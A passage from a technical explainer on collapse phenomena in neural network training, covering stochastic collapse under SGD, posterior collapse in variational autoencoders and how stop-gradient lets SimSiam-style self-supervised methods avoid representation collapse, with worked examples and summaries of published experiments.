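Neural networks contain many places where gradient noise vanishes. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, call a set of parameter values invariant if SGD can never leave it once inside, whatever the batches, batch size or learning rate. They study two kinds:

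- If a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, every example gives them a zero gradient, as long as the neuron's activation function passes through zero. The neuron has vanished.
- If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, every example changes them identically. They remain copies of each other, and the network has in effect lost a neuron.

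Neither kind needs to be a good solution. Whether SGD is drawn towards one depends on a competition between the curvature of the loss and the gradient noise. In one dimension, with the invariant set at θ = 0, the condition for attraction is

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0.

The first term is the curvature of the average loss. D, the strength of the noise, is η/(2β) times the variance of the gradient across examples, where β is the batch size. The noise is zero at θ = 0 and grows in both directions away from it, so D″(0) is positive. Strong enough noise can therefore outweigh a negative curvature.

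Their simplest test uses the loss ¼(θ² − a)², which has minima at θ = ±√a and a maximum at zero. With a = 1, this is the penalty in the camera trap. They added noise of size ζθ, for which the condition becomes ζ² > 2a. They simulated 10,000 runs at each noise level with a = 1.5. The runs settled around the minima at lower noise and collapsed at the maximum at higher noise, changing abruptly near the predicted ζ of 1.73.

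Chen and colleagues then trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, for 100,000 steps at various learning rates. They counted a neuron as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if they differed by less than 10%. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the proportion of independent neurons fell sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that the collapse removed spare capacity.

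All of these classifiers also trained with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero even without noise, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of noise. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the learning rate fixed and replaced some labels with random wrong ones at each step. More label noise also left fewer independent neurons. But when a fixed proportion of labels is wrong, the best forecast is less confident, so this change affects the objective as well as the gradient noise.

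The collapse was useful in this case. At a learning rate of 0.1, loss and accuracy had plateaued by 10,000 steps. When the researchers continued to 20,000 or 40,000 steps before lowering the rate to 0.01, the networks had fewer independent neurons and higher final test accuracy. They explain this with a linear model in which weak patterns in the data, many of them noise, collapse when their strength is below ηζ²/2. Lowering the learning rate η tenfold lowers this threshold tenfold, but a pattern that has already collapsed takes time to return.

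That delay can mislead an experimenter who lowers the learning rate to see whether a collapse reverses. In the camera example, 1,000 updates at η = 0.5 typically shrink a small scale by a factor of about 10²³. At η = 0.1 the scale grows again but takes about 8,800 updates to regain its former size. Starting a new run at the lower rate is faster and easier to interpret.

### Separating noise from step size

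In these models, the strength of the noise depends on the ratio η/β. Three runs can therefore separate it from the length of the steps:

| Run | Learning rate | Batch size | Compared with the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 128 | – |
| B | 0.05 | 64 | Half the step, same noise |
| C | 0.1 | 256 | Same step, half the noise |

If runs A and B collapse but C does not, noise is the likely cause. If A and C collapse but B does not, the likely cause is step size. Run B needs twice as many updates to cover the same training time.

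In the camera example, averaging four examples per update at η = 0.5 removes the collapse. Using one example per update at η = 0.125 gives the same ratio of η to batch size, and the scale grows in that case too.

Real networks have not followed the ratio as closely. When Chen and colleagues varied only the batch size, the number of independent neurons changed in ways their theory did not predict. They suggest that random alterations to the images and sampling without replacement may be responsible. They also kept the number of steps fixed, so runs with larger batches used more examples. Training on all the data at every step removes the sampling noise and gives a clearer comparison where it is feasible.

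It also protects the tests that vary the start, because noise can erase the effect of the start. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose output stays the same when one factor is scaled up and another down. In these models, gradient descent conserves a quantity like the one in the tie, but gradient noise drives it to a value that doesn't depend on the start. In a matrix factorisation, SGD ended close to the predicted balance, about an order of magnitude away from the solution that gradient descent found from the same start.

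We can see this in the tie by adding random noise ε to the scaled comparison, so that the loss on each example is ½(sd − ε)². With equal learning rates, every update multiplies s² − d² by 1 − η²(sd − ε)², so this difference shrinks toward zero. Over a long run, both s and d approach zero wherever they started, but in a short run the outcome would seem to depend on the starting point. If ε has a standard deviation of 1, the difference takes on the order of 100 updates to shrink at η = 0.1 but 10,000 at η = 0.01.

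### Collapse that happens in jumps

Networks may also collapse at different times from different starts. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) models stochastic collapse as percolation, the process by which isolated pieces link up into large clusters. Two identical parts of a network count as linked once their weights come close together, and the link breaks if the weights move apart. In a network built as a binary tree, whole branches can merge at once, whereas in a single flat layer of the same units, the units join clusters one at a time. With 32 units, the tree had merged into one cluster in 47% of 32 training runs, while the flat layer ended with two clusters. These runs used weight decay, which itself helps drive the merging.

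To detect a merger, they measure how much the size of the largest cluster varies between runs, as the variance divided by the squared mean. If a proportion w of the runs has already merged two equal clusters, this relative variance is

w(1 − w)/(1 + w)².

It peaks at 1/8, when a third of the runs have merged. An experimenter who stopped every run then would conclude that two thirds of the starts avoid the collapse, even if the remaining runs were all about to merge. Following the runs for longer would correct the mistake.

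The theory mainly covers SGD. Its extension to Adam and AdamW, the adaptive optimisers behind most large models, depends on a further condition for trapping. Ramachandran and Sra found that this condition held at 50 to 62% of the checkpoints in a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic with AdamW. Relative variance peaked three times in the same run, at epochs 4,500, 9,500 and 20,000, shortly before the model began to solve new problems. Ramachandran and Sra do not claim that the mergers alone caused the improvement, and their guarantee for adaptive optimisers covers only short stretches of training.

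## What did the tests show for variational autoencoders?

Researchers have tried versions of all four tests on variational autoencoders, though rarely on the same model. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because researchers disagree about which quantities belong to the objective and which to the model.

### The model and its training bound

For each input x, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean μ and a variance v for every dimension of a code z. The model draws z at random from the distribution they define, q(z|x), and the decoder rebuilds the input from z. The prior, p(z), is the distribution assumed for the code before any input is given. It is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, in each dimension. The posterior is the distribution of codes that could have produced a given input, and q(z|x) approximates it.

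Ideally, training would maximise the log-likelihood log p(x), which measures how probable the model makes the data. For a neural decoder, that would mean averaging over every possible code, which is usually infeasible. Training therefore maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises codes that depart from the prior. The ELBO never exceeds log p(x), and the gap between them is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the exact posterior. A higher ELBO is better, so a bad local optimum is now a local maximum.

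For one dimension of the code, the KL term is

½(μ² + v − ln v − 1).

A dimension's KL penalty is zero only when its mean μ is 0 and its variance v is 1. In posterior collapse, a dimension has those values for essentially every input, so the decoder receives pure noise from it. A dimension with μ = 1.5 and v = 0.1 has a penalty of about 1.83 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Using that dimension raises the ELBO only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 1.83 nats.

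### Why researchers first blamed the KL term

The KL term seemed the obvious likely cause of the collapse because it is lowest at exactly the collapsed solution. It also penalises information directly. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) restates an earlier result that the average KL term is the sum of the information the code carries about the input and the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Training can lower the penalty by reducing either one.

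Many remedies therefore weaken the KL term. KL annealing gradually raises the term's weight from near zero to 1. The β-VAE uses a constant weight β, which can be set below 1. The free bits method ignores the term's gradient in any dimension where the KL divergence is already below a threshold.

However, the reconstruction term may favour using the code more strongly than the KL penalty favours collapse, so collapse isn't necessarily optimal. Collapse might also happen without the KL term. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, examined that possibility in a model whose exact likelihood they could calculate.

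### When is an unused component optimal?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Probabilistic PCA turns this into a model that generates data as

x = Wz + noise,

where z has a standard normal distribution and the noise has variance σ² in every direction. (The data are centred at zero.) Each column of W is a component, and a column of zeros is a collapsed one.

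Take a principal direction in which the data have variance λ, and a component with weight w along it. The model gives this direction a variance of c = w² + σ². Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood from this direction is

−½(ln c + λ/c),

and its slope in w is

w(λ − c)/c².

The slope is zero at w = 0, so the point where the component is unused is always stationary. For a small positive w, c is close to σ², so the slope has the same sign as λ − σ², the data variance minus the noise variance. If λ is below σ², training pushes w back to zero. If λ is above σ², w grows until w² = λ − σ².

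In this model, a stable collapse is also the best solution. The log-likelihood falls as c rises above λ, and c can't be smaller than σ². So when σ² is at least λ, the best choice is c = σ², which leaves the component unused.

Suppose the data vary along two directions, with variances of 4 and 1, and the designer fixes σ² at 2. The component for the first direction settles at w² = 2. The component for the second collapses to w² = 0, where it scores −0.60, compared with −0.66 at w² = 0.5. If the designer instead fixes σ² at 0.5, the second component scores −0.65 at w² = 0 and −0.50 at w² = 0.5, so collapse is no longer optimal.

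The collapse at σ² = 2 occurs under the exact likelihood, which has no separate KL term. Lucas and colleagues also prove that a linear VAE's ELBO has the same global maximum as the likelihood and adds no local maxima. If the decoder's columns are at right angles, the encoder can match the exact posterior, so the ELBO equals the likelihood at stationary points. Otherwise, rotating the columns slightly leaves the likelihood unchanged but raises the ELBO, because the encoder can match the posterior more closely, so any extra stationary point is a saddle.

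Replacing the ELBO with the exact likelihood changes the objective without moving its optimum. The collapse persists after this change, so the ELBO approximation isn't responsible for it, at least in the linear model.

### Whether the noise variance belongs to the objective

The calculation changes if training can also adjust σ². We can see this by adding a third direction, with variance 0.1, to the example and giving the model only two components. If the second component is unused, the noise has to account for the directions with variances 1 and 0.1, so the best σ² is their average, 0.55. Because the variance of 1 is greater than 0.55, a small weight in that direction now grows. Training ends with σ² = 0.1 and w² = 0.9, and the total score rises from −1.60 to −1.04.

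The same argument works for other data sets. The best noise variance for a collapsed solution is the average variance of the directions that the components leave unexplained. Unless those variances are all equal, at least one direction has above-average variance, and a component can grow along it. Lucas and colleagues, building on a 1999 analysis by Michael Tipping and Christopher Bishop, conclude that learning σ² turns these collapsed local maxima into saddle points, except in degenerate cases.

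The same collapse can therefore count as optimal or as a failure, depending on whether σ² is fixed or learned. If the designer fixes σ² at 2, the best solution leaves the second component unused, and a better optimiser can't help. When σ² is learned, that solution isn't stationary, because lowering σ² improves the score. As with the camera scale, anyone who claims that a VAE's collapse is optimal has to state whether the comparison includes other values of σ².

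Lucas and colleagues found the same effect on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They fixed the noise variance σ² at its best value for 50 principal components and then added more. The likelihood rose at first but fell once there were more than 200 components, so at that noise level it was better to leave the rest unused. When they trained linear VAEs with a learned σ², the final ELBO nearly matched the highest possible likelihood.

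Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, extend the condition to a KL term with weight β. For a linear VAE with fixed noise, a direction collapses at the global optimum when

λ ≤ βσ².

Doubling β therefore has the same effect on this condition as doubling the noise variance. They also prove that the completely collapsed solution is either a saddle point or the global optimum. This agrees with the earlier two-factor example, because the linear encoder and decoder form a product of two factors with squared penalties. In such a model, an experimenter can test whether complete collapse is optimal by checking whether any small change improves the score.

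Wang and Ziyin attribute the collapse to one part of the KL term, the penalty on the mean, ½μ². They show that the collapse condition stays the same if the encoder's variance is held at its prior value. This is compatible with the title of the paper by Lucas and colleagues, "Don't Blame the ELBO!", because the probabilistic model's exact likelihood assumes the same prior over codes and already involves the same trade-off.

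They also object that learning the noise variance doesn't always prevent complete collapse. For example, if the data have variance 1 in every direction, noise with σ² = 1 reproduces the data's distribution exactly, so a code can't improve the likelihood. This is the degenerate case in which all the unexplained variances are equal. To rule out complete collapse for every data set, Wang and Ziyin recommend learning σ² and setting β below 1, which changes the objective.

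### The disagreement over learnable latent variance

A separate dispute is whether learning v, the variance of the encoder's distribution, causes posterior collapse. Wang and Ziyin conclude that it does not, because the collapse condition is the same whether or not training adjusts v. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, reply that learning v is one of the causes.

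Suppose the code has two dimensions but the data justify using only one. The encoder could put the whole signal in one dimension and leave the other at zero, or it could rotate the code by 45 degrees so that both dimensions carry the same signal at about 71% of its original strength. If the variances are fixed and equal, the two versions have the same ELBO. The rotated version still carries only one independent quantity, but neither dimension matches the prior, so by the usual definition neither has collapsed.

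With learnable variances, the unrotated version scores better because the useful dimension can lower its variance while the unused one stays at the prior. Learning the variances therefore aligns the unused direction with a single dimension, which leaves that dimension unused.

The two papers can thus agree on how many independent quantities the code conveys but differ on how many dimensions have collapsed. Rotation can't hide complete collapse, because means that are all zero stay zero when the code is rotated.

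### Starting the noise at different values

Lucas and colleagues then trained nonlinear VAEs with a learned σ², varying only its starting value. The MNIST model had 200 code dimensions, and a convolutional model of CelebA face photographs had 500. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the inputs. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the ELBOs are for the training data.

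| Starting σ² | MNIST: collapsed dimensions | MNIST: ELBO | CelebA: collapsed dimensions | CelebA: ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.75% | −1022.2 | 53.32% | −51,109.5 |
| 1 | 47.88% | −1011.1 | 54.76% | −50,631.2 |
| 0.1 | 29.25% | −1025.4 | 28.84% | −50,646.9 |
| 0.01 | 23.00% | −1030.6 | 5.64% | −51,285.0 |
| 0.001 | 27.00% | −1038.7 | 0.00% | −51,695.1 |

On MNIST, the starting value of the noise variance mattered, although the learned value ended between 1.18 and 1.32 in every case. Runs that started at 10 finished about 11 nats below those that started at 1, a larger gap than the reported variation between runs. The runs that started at 10 therefore failed to reach a better solution that existed. This supports the suggestion by Lucas and colleagues that local optima contribute to collapse in deep VAEs.

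But less collapse did not mean a better ELBO. Among the MNIST runs that started at 10, 1 and 0.001, those from 0.001 had the fewest collapsed dimensions and the lowest ELBO. Of all five starting values, the two that led to the least collapse also gave the two worst ELBOs. The runs with the best average ELBO had nearly half their dimensions collapsed.

On CelebA, runs that started at 1 and 0.1 had ELBOs about 16 nats apart, well within the variation between runs, yet one left almost twice as many dimensions unused. The runs with no collapse scored worst.

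Many of the unused dimensions may have been unnecessary. The runs from low starting values may also have ended at a different kind of poor solution, with active but badly organised codes. We can't use the percentages to distinguish these cases. An experimenter could reactivate the unused dimensions of the best model, continue training and see whether the ELBO rose.

The runs with fixed noise are harder to compare, because each value of σ² defines a different objective. Lucas and colleagues therefore found the best σ² for each trained MNIST model and recomputed its ELBO with that value. Training at σ² = 10 collapsed about 90% of the dimensions and gave a recomputed ELBO of −1098.2. Training at σ² = 0.001 collapsed none, but the recomputed ELBO was lower, at −1744.7. Training at σ² = 1 collapsed 27% and gave a recomputed ELBO of −1018.3.

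NeurIPS reviewers of *Don't Blame the ELBO!* (2019) questioned how much of this follows from the linear theory. One objected that the linear analysis doesn't apply to nonlinear models and that the experiments hadn't directly shown the same optimisation problem in deep VAEs. Another thought the main results might only show that VAEs are hard to initialise, which the theory didn't explain. A third defended the paper because it traced the problem to the likelihood rather than to the VAE itself.

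The objection is fair for the table above. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model doesn't predict the gap between starting values once training adjusts σ². Their proof that the ELBO adds no local maxima also fails for a nonlinear encoder, even with a linear decoder. When they trained linear decoders with different encoders, no deeper encoder did better than the linear one.

### Bad local optima in deeper models

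Dai and colleagues showed that even a slight nonlinearity can make collapse a bad local optimum. This is the last of their five kinds of posterior collapse, which differ in whether the collapse is optimal:

| Situation | Status of the collapse |
|---|---|
| The code has more dimensions than the data need | Optimal and harmless |
| The noise variance is fixed too high, or the KL weight is too large | Optimal for that setting, but reconstructions are poor |
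| A flexible decoder learns different noise variances for different codes | Degenerate: the likelihood can grow without limit by fitting one data point with vanishing noise |
| The decoder can model the data without the code | Can be optimal, with a good likelihood |
| Training stops at a bad local optimum | Not optimal |

To construct the bad local optimum, they passed the output of a linear decoder through a function that returns zero for any number between −α and α and moves every other number towards zero by α. With α = 0, the decoder is linear and the collapsed solution is only a saddle point. For every α above zero, however small, they proved that there is a data set for which the model has both a solution that reconstructs the data perfectly and a collapsed local optimum, even when training adjusts σ².

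The example has two data points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a one-dimensional code. The collapsed model ignores the code, always outputs the average (0, 0), and learns a noise variance of 1. A model that encodes which point it received can reconstruct both and shrink the noise variance towards zero, so its score rises without limit.

Small steps don't lead there because a small decoder weight w has almost no effect. The output changes only if |wz| exceeds α. If w = α/5, a code drawn from the prior would have to be more than five standard deviations from zero to change the output, which happens about once in 1.7 million draws. The encoder could move its mean that far, but the KL penalty on a mean of 5 is 12.5 nats. Both parts of the model would have to change a lot before either change improved the score.

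Practical decoders don't use this function, so Dai and colleagues also looked for bad optima in ordinary networks. They removed the KL term and trained autoencoders with 1 to 10 hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The training error fell as they added the first layers but rose once the networks were deep enough. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 photographs and residual networks on four image collections showed a similar pattern.

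A deeper network of this kind can reproduce a shallower one by passing the signal unchanged through the extra layers, so its lowest possible training error can't be higher. The observed rise in error must therefore come from the optimisation. Each network trained for 250,000 steps, so some may have been improving slowly rather than permanently stuck. Dai and colleagues allow for this by saying that the networks ended at bad local minima or plateaus.

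Poor reconstruction can then lead to collapse through the learned noise. With the other parameters held fixed, the best σ² equals the average squared reconstruction error per data dimension. If a deep network leaves an error of 1.2, the learned noise variance is also 1.2, and by the linear condition, encoding a direction with variance 1 no longer improves the objective. Dai and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild smoothness conditions, for any decoder that uses its code there is a finite noise variance at which the fully collapsed solution scores better.

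So optimisation can fail and the objective can favour collapse in the same run. Training fails to find a good autoencoder, the noise estimate σ² rises to match the reconstruction error, and the objective then favours an unused code at that noise level. Learning σ² doesn't help if the network can't reduce the reconstruction error.

Among VAEs trained on CelebA, deeper networks had more encoder standard deviations close to 1, as this explanation predicts. But this is an association, and the main comparisons use reconstruction error rather than the ELBO. A more direct test would be to copy a trained shallow VAE into a deeper one and compare the copy's ELBO with that of the deep model trained from scratch.

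### Updating the encoder more often, and annealing the KL term

In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), He, Spokoyny and colleagues propose another landscape explanation. They suggest that early in training the encoder lags behind the exact posterior, which keeps changing as the decoder learns. The decoder then receives codes that carry little information about the input and learns to ignore them.

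Their remedy keeps the same ELBO and model, and changes only the order of the updates. Early in training, they update the encoder many times before each decoder update, which resembles giving the encoder a higher learning rate. They report that this avoided collapse and gave a higher likelihood on unseen data than strong models that predict each word or pixel from the preceding ones.

This is good evidence for the landscape explanation, because a collapsed VAE with such a decoder is effectively one of those models without a code. Likelihood on unseen data isn't the same as the training ELBO, but a solution that used its code was evidently at least competitive. But lag can't explain every collapse. Lucas and colleagues found that components can collapse even when the encoder matches the exact posterior.

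KL annealing is a less clean test because it temporarily changes the objective, and the results have been mixed. Lucas and colleagues found that the posterior typically collapsed again once ordinary ELBO training resumed. In those cases, training started from a solution that used the code and moved away from it, so the ordinary ELBO probably favoured the collapse over the annealed solution. Dai and colleagues found that annealing somewhat improved VAE reconstructions on Fashion-MNIST, but they remained worse than those of the corresponding autoencoders.

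Annealing also can't undo a complete collapse once the VAE has reached a stationary point. The KL term's gradient is zero there, so the reconstruction term's gradient must be zero too, and changing the relative weight of the two terms leaves both gradients at zero.

*Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) finds that a linear VAE collapses when β exceeds a threshold and that a suitable annealing schedule speeds up its convergence. Faster convergence would help a run that had to stop early, even if annealing didn't change the solution the run was approaching. The analysis assumes that training uses each example only once, which is rarely true in practice.

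### Decoders that can do without the code

If the decoder is powerful enough, using the code may not raise the ELBO. Suppose that each input is a fair coin flip. A decoder that ignores the code and predicts heads with probability ½ has an ELBO of −ln 2, or about −0.69. A code that always conveyed the result would raise the reconstruction term to zero, but its KL penalty would be at least ln 2, so the ELBO would be no higher than if the decoder ignored the code.

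In a standard VAE, the penalty for encoding heads or tails is slightly more than ln 2, so collapse scores better instead of tying. The penalty would be exactly ln 2 only if the codes for heads and tails divided the prior into two parts that don't overlap, which normal distributions can't do.

Lucas and colleagues mention a similar earlier result that, with unlimited capacity, solutions with equal ELBOs can range from full use of the code to complete collapse. Demisse found nearly equal scores in practice with PixelCNN, a decoder that predicts each pixel from those before it. Two models scored 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, a difference of less than 1%, but one used 6.2 times as much of its decoder's capacity for the code as the other.

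In a conditional VAE, the decoder receives an extra input alongside the code, such as the visible part of a damaged picture. Dang and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the correlation between this input and the output helps determine how many dimensions collapse.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still disagree about whether posterior collapse is a failure of optimisation. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) that it is not merely an optimisation failure. They extend the linear condition to nonlinear VAEs with Gaussian noise and predict collapse when σ² exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction.

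The researchers tested this on 256,000 samples of eight-dimensional Gaussian data whose largest variance was 1. The encoder and decoder each had two hidden layers, and the code had four dimensions. As the researchers raised the fixed noise variance σ², the KL divergence fell, reaching zero at σ² = 1, as predicted.

The condition comes from an analysis of when the collapsed solution becomes stable, and a stable solution isn't always optimal. For Gaussian data the two coincide, so this test can't tell them apart. For clustered data, collapse can be stable without being optimal. Take 100 equally likely points in 100 dimensions, each lying 10 units along its own axis. The largest variance in any direction is 1, so the condition predicts collapse at σ² = 1.1. A collapsed model always outputs the average of the points and has a reconstruction loss of 45 nats. Identifying the point takes ln 100,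 or about 4.6 nats, and a nonlinear VAE could do it with a total loss below 10 nats, so collapse is far from optimal here even though it may well be stable.

The collapse that Li and colleagues' condition identifies can therefore be optimal on one data set and a trap on another. They call the condition an approximate criterion, and it is most useful as a warning that the chosen noise level is too high.

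Two papers approach posterior collapse from outside the usual VAE setting. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) connects it to an old problem in factor analysis, where the data do not fully determine the hidden factors. According to the paper, deeper generative models should be more prone to collapse because the indeterminacy carries over from layer to layer. *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (2026) studies deep Gaussian processes, which stack layers of random functions, and attributes their collapse to an optimisation problem.

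Demisse's analysis of VAE training finds that as the encoder's standard deviation in a dimension approaches 1, the reconstruction gradient can vanish faster than the KL gradient, and the dimension then collapses. In theory, a dimension can settle at an active solution only if the reconstruction gradient is at least as large as the KL gradient. On CIFAR-10 images, however, the threshold that best separated active from collapsed dimensions was a reconstruction-to-KL gradient ratio of about 0.006. This threshold classified dimensions with 99.8% accuracy, so it is a good indicator of collapse, but it can't show whether using the collapsed dimensions would have raised the ELBO.

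The proposed remedy gives the decoder less noise than the KL term is based on. If the encoder's standard deviation is s, the model samples with a standard deviation of s^λ, where λ is now an exponent of at least 1, but still computes the KL term from s. The number of collapsed dimensions fell from 16 to 1 on a black-and-white version of MNIST and from 13 to 0 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Reconstruction improved on both.

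This change to the sampling step also alters the training objective, although Demisse presents it as leaving the objective alone. With s = 0.5 and an exponent of 2, the decoder receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The correct KL penalty for that noise is about 0.6 nats higher than the one the method applies. The total can therefore exceed log p(x), so it is no longer a lower bound, and codes that carry information are penalised less. The disappearance of the collapse therefore doesn't show that using those dimensions would raise the original ELBO. Rescoring both models with the correct penalty for the noise each one uses would give a fair comparison.

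## Why does training sometimes avoid a collapse that its objective prefers?

Demisse's remedy changes the objective by altering the sampling step. Some methods that learn from unlabelled images instead keep the stated loss and change how training responds to it. They can reach a useful solution even though a collapsed one has a lower loss, so they belong in the cell of the earlier grid where collapse is optimal but training does not reach it.

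These methods make two altered copies, or views, of each image, for example by cropping it differently and shifting its colours. The loss is low when an encoder gives both views similar representations. The designer wants the encoder to ignore these changes but keep what the image shows. However, an encoder that gives every image the same representation also matches the views perfectly, so no encoder can achieve a lower loss.

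### How stop-gradient works

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, introduced a method called SimSiam. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns the two views into representations z₁ and z₂.
2. A small second network, the predictor, turns z₁ into a prediction of z₂.
3. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the prediction and z₂. Its lowest value is −1, when the two point in the same direction.
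4. The gradient calculation treats z₂ as a constant, although it came from the same encoder. This is the stop-gradient.
5. The same calculation runs with the views swapped, and both networks then take a step.

Each representation therefore passes a gradient back to the encoder when it feeds the predictor, but not when it serves as the target.

A model with two numbers shows what this does. Let each input x be a number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each view add independent noise with variance 0.25. The encoder multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. With squared error in place of cosine similarity, the average loss is

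L = ½w²(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25).

The bracket is never below 0.45, a value it takes at p = 0.8. The loss is therefore zero only at w = 0, which is the collapse. Ordinary gradient flow always shrinks w, because

dw/dt = −w(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25).

With stop-gradient, only the prediction side contributes to the slope, and the equations become

dw/dt = wp(1 − 1.25p)  and  dp/dt = w²(1 − 1.25p).

Now w grows whenever p is between 0 and 0.8. A run that starts at w = 0.5 and p = 0.2 ends at w ≈ 0.92 and p = 0.8. Its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.19 on the way, which cannot happen under gradient flow on L.

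These updates don't follow the slope of any other function of w and p either. For any smooth function, differentiating the slope in w with respect to p gives the same result as differentiating the slope in p with respect to w. Here the two results are w(1 − 2.5p) and w(2 − 2.5p), which differ unless w = 0.

"Globally optimal" is therefore ambiguous for this method. The stated loss has its global minimum at w = 0. If we hold the target fixed, however, the best prediction is p = 0.8 for any w, so collapse has no advantage. We can still compare the two solutions to see which has the lower stated loss, but that comparison no longer predicts where training will go.

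The predictor is essential in this model. If p is fixed at 1, stop-gradient only halves the speed at which w shrinks.

### The SimSiam ablation

Chen and He removed these parts one at a time from a network that trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured how well a linear classifier could predict a photograph's class from the frozen representations.

| Version | Accuracy | Did it collapse? |
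|---|---|---|
| Complete SimSiam | 67.7% | No |
| Without stop-gradient | 0.1% | Yes |
| Without the predictor | 0.1% | Yes |
| Predictor fixed at random weights | 1.5% | No, but the loss stayed high |

Without stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached −1 and the outputs became constant. The architecture and all other settings were unchanged, so the network could represent the collapsed solution and nothing else in the design prevented it. The last row shows why accuracy alone can't diagnose a collapse.

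BYOL, an earlier method of the same kind, takes its targets from a second encoder whose weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's weights. Its designers originally thought that this average prevented collapse, because accuracy fell to 0.3% without it. Chen and He note that the designers later reached 66.9% without the average by making the predictor's learning rate ten times higher.

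Chen and He suggested that SimSiam alternates between choosing a target for each image and fitting the encoder to those targets. To test this, they replaced the predictor with a running average of each image's past representations and still got 55.0% accuracy. They added that this hypothesis describes what SimSiam may be optimising but does not explain why it avoids collapse.

Whether training collapses also depends on which side the gradient passes through. If we fix the prediction in the two-number model and train the target instead, w changes at the rate −w(1.25 − p) and shrinks at p = 0.8. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports that a mirrored version of SimSiam does collapse. It attributes the difference to the part of the gradient that all images share, which pushes representations away from their common centre in SimSiam and towards it in the mirrored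 version.

### Predictor speed and weight decay

Tian, Chen and Ganguli gave an early explanation of these results in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021). They proved that without stop-gradient, the encoder's weights in a linear network go to zero under a mild condition on the curvature. With stop-gradient and some simplifying assumptions, each direction of the representation follows the two-number equations above, plus terms for weight decay and a separate learning rate for the predictor.

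If the predictor learns α times as fast as the encoder and there is no weight decay, w² − p²/α stays constant during training, like the conserved quantity in the camera tie. A run is sure to escape collapse if this constant is positive. Starting from w = 0.5 and p = −0.8, equal learning rates make the constant −0.39, and the run collapses. With α = 4 the constant is 0.09, and the run ends at p = 0.8 with w back at 0.5. A very fast predictor doesn't help, because it reaches 0.8 before the encoder has learned anything.

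Weight decay of strength η pulls every run towards the curve w² = p²/α. Along that curve,

dp/dt = p[p(1 − 1.25p) − η].

The growth term p(1 − 1.25p) is at most 0.2, so collapse is unavoidable once η exceeds 0.2. At η = 0.1, a run on the curve collapses if p starts below about 0.12 and otherwise settles near 0.68. Some decay is still useful because it erases the effect of a poor initialization on the encoder and makes the encoder grow along with the predictor. On STL-10, a smaller image dataset, BYOL with a linear predictor reached 74.5% with a little weight decay and 70.6% with none.

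When Tian and colleagues forced the predictor's matrix to be symmetric, accuracy on STL-10 was 75.1% with a moving-average target and only 36.6% without one. The theory correctly predicted that raising the predictor's learning rate would make the version without the target work too, with the stated loss unchanged.

*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to methods that predict the representation of one part of an input from another. It predicts learning when the drive that builds up a feature exceeds the decay that shrinks it, and collapse otherwise. Across more than 800 configurations, the predictor's scale and input masking shifted this balance, while the moving average affected the timescale.

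### A minimal model in which collapse comes late

The two-number model collapses without stop-gradient because noise makes perfect prediction impossible. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a few awkward examples have the same effect, and that it can take a long time to appear.

They remove the network altogether and let training move the representations directly. There are n classes with N examples each. Every class i has a trainable label vector vᵢ, and every ordinary example has a vector u that should match the label of its class. A fraction r of the examples is "frustrated", meaning that no single label fits them, and the model represents each of these by a vector s that should match every label at once. The loss is

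ℓ = Σ(u − vᵢ)² + Σ(s − vᵢ)²,

where the first sum covers the (1 − r)N ordinary examples of each class and the second pairs each of the rN shared examples with all n labels.

With r = 0, the loss is zero whenever every example sits on its own label, whether or not the labels differ, so collapsed and uncollapsed solutions tie. Each label ends at the average of its own starting position and those of its examples, so different classes generally stay apart.

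With any frustration, only the collapsed solutions have zero loss, because a shared example can match all the labels only if the labels coincide. The loss is also convex, so gradient flow can't get stuck at a higher loss and reaches a collapsed solution from every starting point.

Training approaches the collapse slowly, though. Suppose two labels sit at −1 and +1, and a fraction r = 5% of the examples are shared. The shared examples settle at 0. The average position of everything that should match the label at +1 is then 0.95, so the label moves inwards a little, its ordinary examples follow, and the process repeats. For large N, ordinary examples gather around their class average at a rate γ, set by the learning rate, but the distance between labels shrinks at a rate of only about γr. By time 3/γ, the spread within each class has fallen to 5% of its initial value, while the distance between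 labels is still about 86% of its initial value. That distance takes until about 60/γ to fall to 5%.

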